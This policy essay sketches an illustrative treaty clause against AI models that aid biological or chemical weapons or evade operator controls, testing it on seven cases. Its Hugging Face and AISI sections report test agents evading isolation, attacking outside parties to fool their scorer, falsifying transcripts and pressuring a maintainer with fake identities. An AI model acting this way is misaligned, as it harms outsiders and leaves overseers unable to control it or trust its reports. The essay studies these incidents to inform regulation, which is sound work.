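The two weapons conventions already forbid states from making a biological weapon or a nerve agent with the help of AI, but they have no rules for a model that could help somebody else make one. The text below illustrates how a combined definition might cover such models. No government has proposed it, and it is short so that its weak points are easy to find.

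- **Weapons clause.** States prohibit AI models able to give substantial help in making biological or chemical weapons, except where intended for permitted purposes, as long as the models' capabilities, safeguards and access are consistent with such purposes. The permitted purposes are medicine, public health, agriculture, industry, research and protection.
- **Behaviour clause.** Whatever the purpose, states prohibit the release or continued running of AI systems that copy themselves to other computers without authorisation, or that evade the controls their operators use to isolate, monitor or stop them. Research on these behaviours in a declared and sealed laboratory is exempt.
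- **Annex.** Developers must declare a model and let inspectors test it if, with its safeguards off, it can design a more harmful germ or toxin, plan the production of a Schedule 1 chemical, or carry out the main steps of copying itself. The annex does not define the prohibition.

The weapons clause takes the phrases "except where" and "as long as" from Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It refers to capabilities, safeguards and access instead of types and quantities, because the number of copies is little evidence of purpose when copying is so easy. The clause also leaves law enforcement out of the permitted purposes, because police don't need help making poisons and governments have stretched that exception before.

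The table gives verdicts on seven cases. Under the lists alone, only what the annex or the behaviour clause names is unlawful. Under the purpose test alone, there is a breach only if somebody intends harm, and nobody checks whether safeguards and access fit the claimed purpose. Five cases are invented. The other two happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model attacked a real software project during a test by Britain's AISI.

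| Case | Lists alone | Purpose alone | Illustrative text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen-design model for vaccines, with controlled access | Prohibited | Lawful | Lawful, with declaration and testing |
| The same model with its weights published | Prohibited | Lawful if the publisher means well | Prohibited, because the access does not fit the purpose |
| Dangerous model built by a safety institute for testing | Prohibited | Lawful | Lawful in a sealed network, but no limit on how dangerous |
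| General-purpose model misused by one customer | Depends on the model's abilities, not on the customer | Customer in breach | Customer in breach; unclear whether the model becomes unlawful |
| New capability missing from the annex | Lawful | Prohibited if intended for weapons | Covered by the weapons clause, but nobody has to declare it |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Prohibited, as evasion of controls | No breach | Prohibited, under the behaviour clause |
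| Model attacks a real project during an AISI test | Probably not covered | No breach | Probably not covered |

### Substantial help

The weapons clause applies only to models that give "substantial help", so someone has to measure how much help a model gives. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends uplift studies with human volunteers, because nobody can reliably measure catastrophes.

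Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, ran a study of this kind for Amazon. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The volunteers had a little scientific training, which for chemistry meant at least one university-level course but no degree. Each planned an attack meant to cause 100 or more casualties, using either a search engine or the model, and experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The model's instructions sometimes matched those of an expert teacher, but the study confirmed a material improvement only in plans for radiological weapons. The weapons clause would therefore cover this model if "help" meant good instruction, but probably not if it meant better results than a search engine gives.

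A requirement of statistical significance would let a developer escape the prohibition by running a small study. Suppose 10% of novices write a workable plan with a search engine and 20% with a model. In a study with 20 people in each group, that is two successes against four, which could easily be luck. With 200 people in each group, it is 20 against 40, and a study of that size would usually detect the difference. The clause would have to set a minimum size for studies, and the cost of meeting it would fall hardest on small developers.

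The comparison also shifts over time, because Gupta and colleagues measure help against what people can achieve with other publicly available tools. If those tools come to include a dangerous AI model, every later model of the same strength adds nothing and becomes lawful. Drafters could instead compare models with the tools available at a fixed date, before such models existed, but in a few years nearly every model would give more help than those tools, and the clause would cover many models that add no danger.

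Tests of AI models also go out of date, and a result for one generation is little guide to the next. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied conversations from a 2025 laboratory trial and found that the models had often given novices wrong advice. Models from 2026 did better. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports a stronger result, that non-experts using models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet.

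The choice of volunteers matters most for the pathogen-design model. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, explains that biosecurity specialists first divided AI risks into those from chatbots, which made dangerous knowledge available to novices, and those from specialised biological models, which let experts do more than they could before. A test on novices might exempt the specialised models. The clause should therefore read "substantial help to any person, including an expert". This wording would cover a lot of ordinary biology software, but that is acceptable because a covered model is still lawful if its developer can justify it.

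### The vaccine model

A company trains a model to design altered viruses so that vaccine makers can prepare for new strains. It runs the model on its own servers and gives access only to laboratories it has checked. The lists alone would ban this useful tool, while a purpose test alone would allow it without oversight. Under the illustrative text, the company may offer the model but must declare it and show that its customers and safeguards fit vaccine work.

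Controlled access to biological design tools may protect less than it seems to. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four AI coding agents could rebuild such tools. Each agent had 12 hours, one graphics chip, the training data, and either the published paper or only its abstract. All four matched a closed-source molecule design tool on the measure the researchers chose. With only the abstract, Claude Opus 5 also slightly beat ProteinMPNN, a well-known protein design tool. Attempts cost between $13 and $31 on average.

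None of the agents clearly rebuilt the most complex tool. One scored well on it only by returning known protein structures instead of training a model. The agents may have remembered some of ProteinMPNN's code, which is public, and each score covered a single function. Even so, a company that restricts its model but publishes a full paper about it may have revealed more than it intended.

Drafters could make "access" include any description detailed enough to rebuild the model, but that would censor ordinary science, and an abstract was enough to rebuild ProteinMPNN. A better target is the training data, which Muthupandiyan and colleagues gave the agents. If "access" covered specially collected data, the vaccine company would have to protect its data as well as its model. Other vaccine researchers could not use that data, though, and the rule could not restrict data that is already public.

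Now the company publishes the model's weights. Its purpose hasn't changed, so it still passes a bare purpose test. But the release violates the weapons clause, because giving everyone access is not consistent with making vaccines.

The publisher might reply that it had first made the model safe by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, as Moonshot did with security material. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes models trained without viral proteins, which did worse on viral proteins but no worse on others. But the protection may not survive further training by somebody else, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). A vaccine company can hardly use the method, since its model has to work on viral proteins.

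Filtering could still keep other published models outside the prohibition, but the clause is unclear about them. A filtered model may be harmless when published and dangerous after a week of extra training, so it is hard to say whether it is "able" to help. The clause could cover any model that somebody could make dangerous for less than a set sum, such as $10,000. Testers would then have to try to undo every model's safeguards, and the same sum would buy more training each year.

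The greater harm would be to open publication in general. AISI found that two recent open models performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If biology follows the same pattern and a leading closed model gives substantial help with weapons, the best open models will do so within months, and the clause will forbid their publication. Both open models AISI tested are Chinese, and Beijing would probably see the clause as aimed at its companies. Drafters could exempt published models, but then anyone could escape the clause by publishing.

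### The safety institute's model

A government institute trains a model to plan the production of toxins so that it can test whether its monitors would notice someone misusing such a model. The weapons clause permits this protective work if the institute keeps only a few copies on a sealed network, restricts them to the staff who need them and deletes them afterwards.

The clause does not limit how dangerous the model may be. An institute can always argue that it must stay ahead of what criminals might build, and the same argument made American biodefence projects so hard to judge. An AI treaty could reduce the problem by allowing each state only one declared and sealed facility, much as the chemical convention does for Schedule 1 production.

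Universities and independent testers, which have often found problems that governments missed, would no longer be able to do this research. Licensing a few of them would reduce the loss but add sites to inspect. Forbidding test models more capable than those already on sale would be a mistake, because the institute could then study a danger only after it had reached customers.

### The customer and the capability that nobody listed

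The weapons clause, like Article II, applies the prohibition to the thing itself. A literal reading might make the whole model unlawful as soon as one customer intends to make a weapon, while a loose reading would never prohibit a popular model, since nearly all its users have no such intention.

The solution is to attach the prohibition to acts: "No person may train, offer, publish or use such a model except for permitted purposes." Each person then answers for their own purpose, as far as that can be established. The customer is in breach, but the company is not, provided its safeguards and customer checks were consistent with a lawful service. Adding "knew or should have known" would keep companies from benefiting from ignorance about their customers, but it would also lead to more monitoring of private conversations.

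The customer may also get the help from two products, neither enough alone. The tools in the ReproBAIT tests came from general programming agents, and RAND, an American research organisation, warns that agents able to operate biological tools may lower the expertise that a malicious user needs. The words "alone or together with tools that are easy to obtain" would cover such a pair, but also every strong programming model, whose developers would have to show that their safeguards fit. Some safeguards already work in this area, since Claude Fable 5 refused to take part in the ReproBAIT tests, but the people it refused were safety researchers.

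The last hypothetical case is a model with an ability that the annex does not list, such as dividing a dangerous experiment among several automated laboratories so that none of them recognises it. The lists alone would allow this model, but the weapons clause covers it from the first day because it gives substantial help, whether or not the ability is listed. An honest developer must therefore restrict access to the model, and a customer who uses it to make a weapon is in breach.

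But nobody has to declare the ability, so inspectors have no reason to look for it, as with the Novichoks before 2019. The annex could end with a general entry for any other ability that the developer has reason to believe gives substantial help with weapons. Cautious companies would then report far too much. A company that did no testing would have nothing to report, so the entry would also need to require testing. Testing is expensive, though the largest developers already do much of it.

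### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first real test of the behaviour clause is a series of events in July 2026, reconstructed in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit known software flaws, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some agents, usually ones that had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages.

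About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that they recognised was outside their task. Their main aim was to learn how the program that scored them worked so that they could fool it.

The weapons clause does not apply. OpenAI would not breach a purpose test either, because it wanted only to measure its models. The behaviour clause applies because the agents evaded the controls that were supposed to isolate them. OpenAI might claim the exemption for sealed laboratories, since it believed that the agents were isolated. Drafters should therefore limit the exemption to laboratories that are "sealed in fact". A company that took every reasonable care would then be in breach if its seal failed, but without those words the exemption would protect companies that never checked their seals.

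The clause is less clear about what has to stop. Several models took part, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal one. If the forbidden "system" is the model, OpenAI might have to withdraw every product built on GPT-5.6 Sol, including ones that only answer customers' letters. If it is the model together with its tools and instructions, the company could change one tool and call the result a new system. The second, narrower meaning is more workable if the company must show that its change removed the behaviour.

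Inspectors would also need reliable records. The agents studied how to alter the transcripts of their own work, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined. The clause should therefore require operators to keep logs that their agents cannot access. The extra storage and engineering would cost little compared with the tests themselves.

### The test that reached a stranger

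AISI ran a simulated hacking exercise 122 times that month with seven models. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, it proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, then created fake identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

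The behaviour clause probably does not cover this attack on a stranger. It names self-copying and breaking out of a test environment, the two behaviours drafters would think of first, and the agent did neither. It had no need to break out, because AISI had given it internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to learn the most that the models could do. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, but this spread a plan without copying a system.

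Adding "or that attack or deceive people outside their task" would cover the case, but without a threshold it would also cover an agent that gives a website a false name. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its hacking evaluations, so agents would probably break such a broad rule all the time. A threshold of serious or attempted serious harm would bring back some of the judgement that a flat ban is meant to avoid.

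The amended clause would put the British government in breach, since AISI belongs to it. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published an account a week later, but a state that hid the same event would be equally in breach. Drafters could excuse an operator that stops the behaviour at once and reports it within, say, 14 days. That would encourage openness, but it would not help the victim and would also excuse poor preparation. AISI acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable, and a fast report would have helped little if the maintainer had accepted the code. An operator should be able to use the excuse only once, and only if it then changes its methods.

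Asking whether the system knew that its target was real would not work, even if it might seem fairer. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) shows why. In its reasoning, the model had called the maintainer a simulated character. AISI researchers took the model's summary of its progress from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection.

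With about four additions, the model usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A rule that depended on the system's knowledge would have to specify whether to judge that knowledge by the system's answers or by its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues found the same gap between answers and actions, usually smaller, in most of the other models they tested.

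Some of the model's justifications were also poor. It treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, but a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. An inspector who relied on the model's stated reasons could mistake an attack for an honest error.

The last difficulty with the wording is that the clause forbids the "continued running" of systems that behave in the listed ways without specifying whether behaviour in a simulation counts. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software projects in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. If simulated attacks count, OpenAI would have to withdraw the model although it harmed nobody in those tests, but if only real attacks count, regulators could not act until a system had attacked a real victim.

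The annex offers a compromise in which a simulated attack could trigger a declaration and closer inspection, while an attack on a real target would be a breach. Companies might then prefer to run fewer simulations, so the annex would have to require them. Inspectors would also have to allow for models that recognise a test. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction of the July attack because it too often recognised that the situation was simulated, and such a model may behave better under inspection than in ordinary use.
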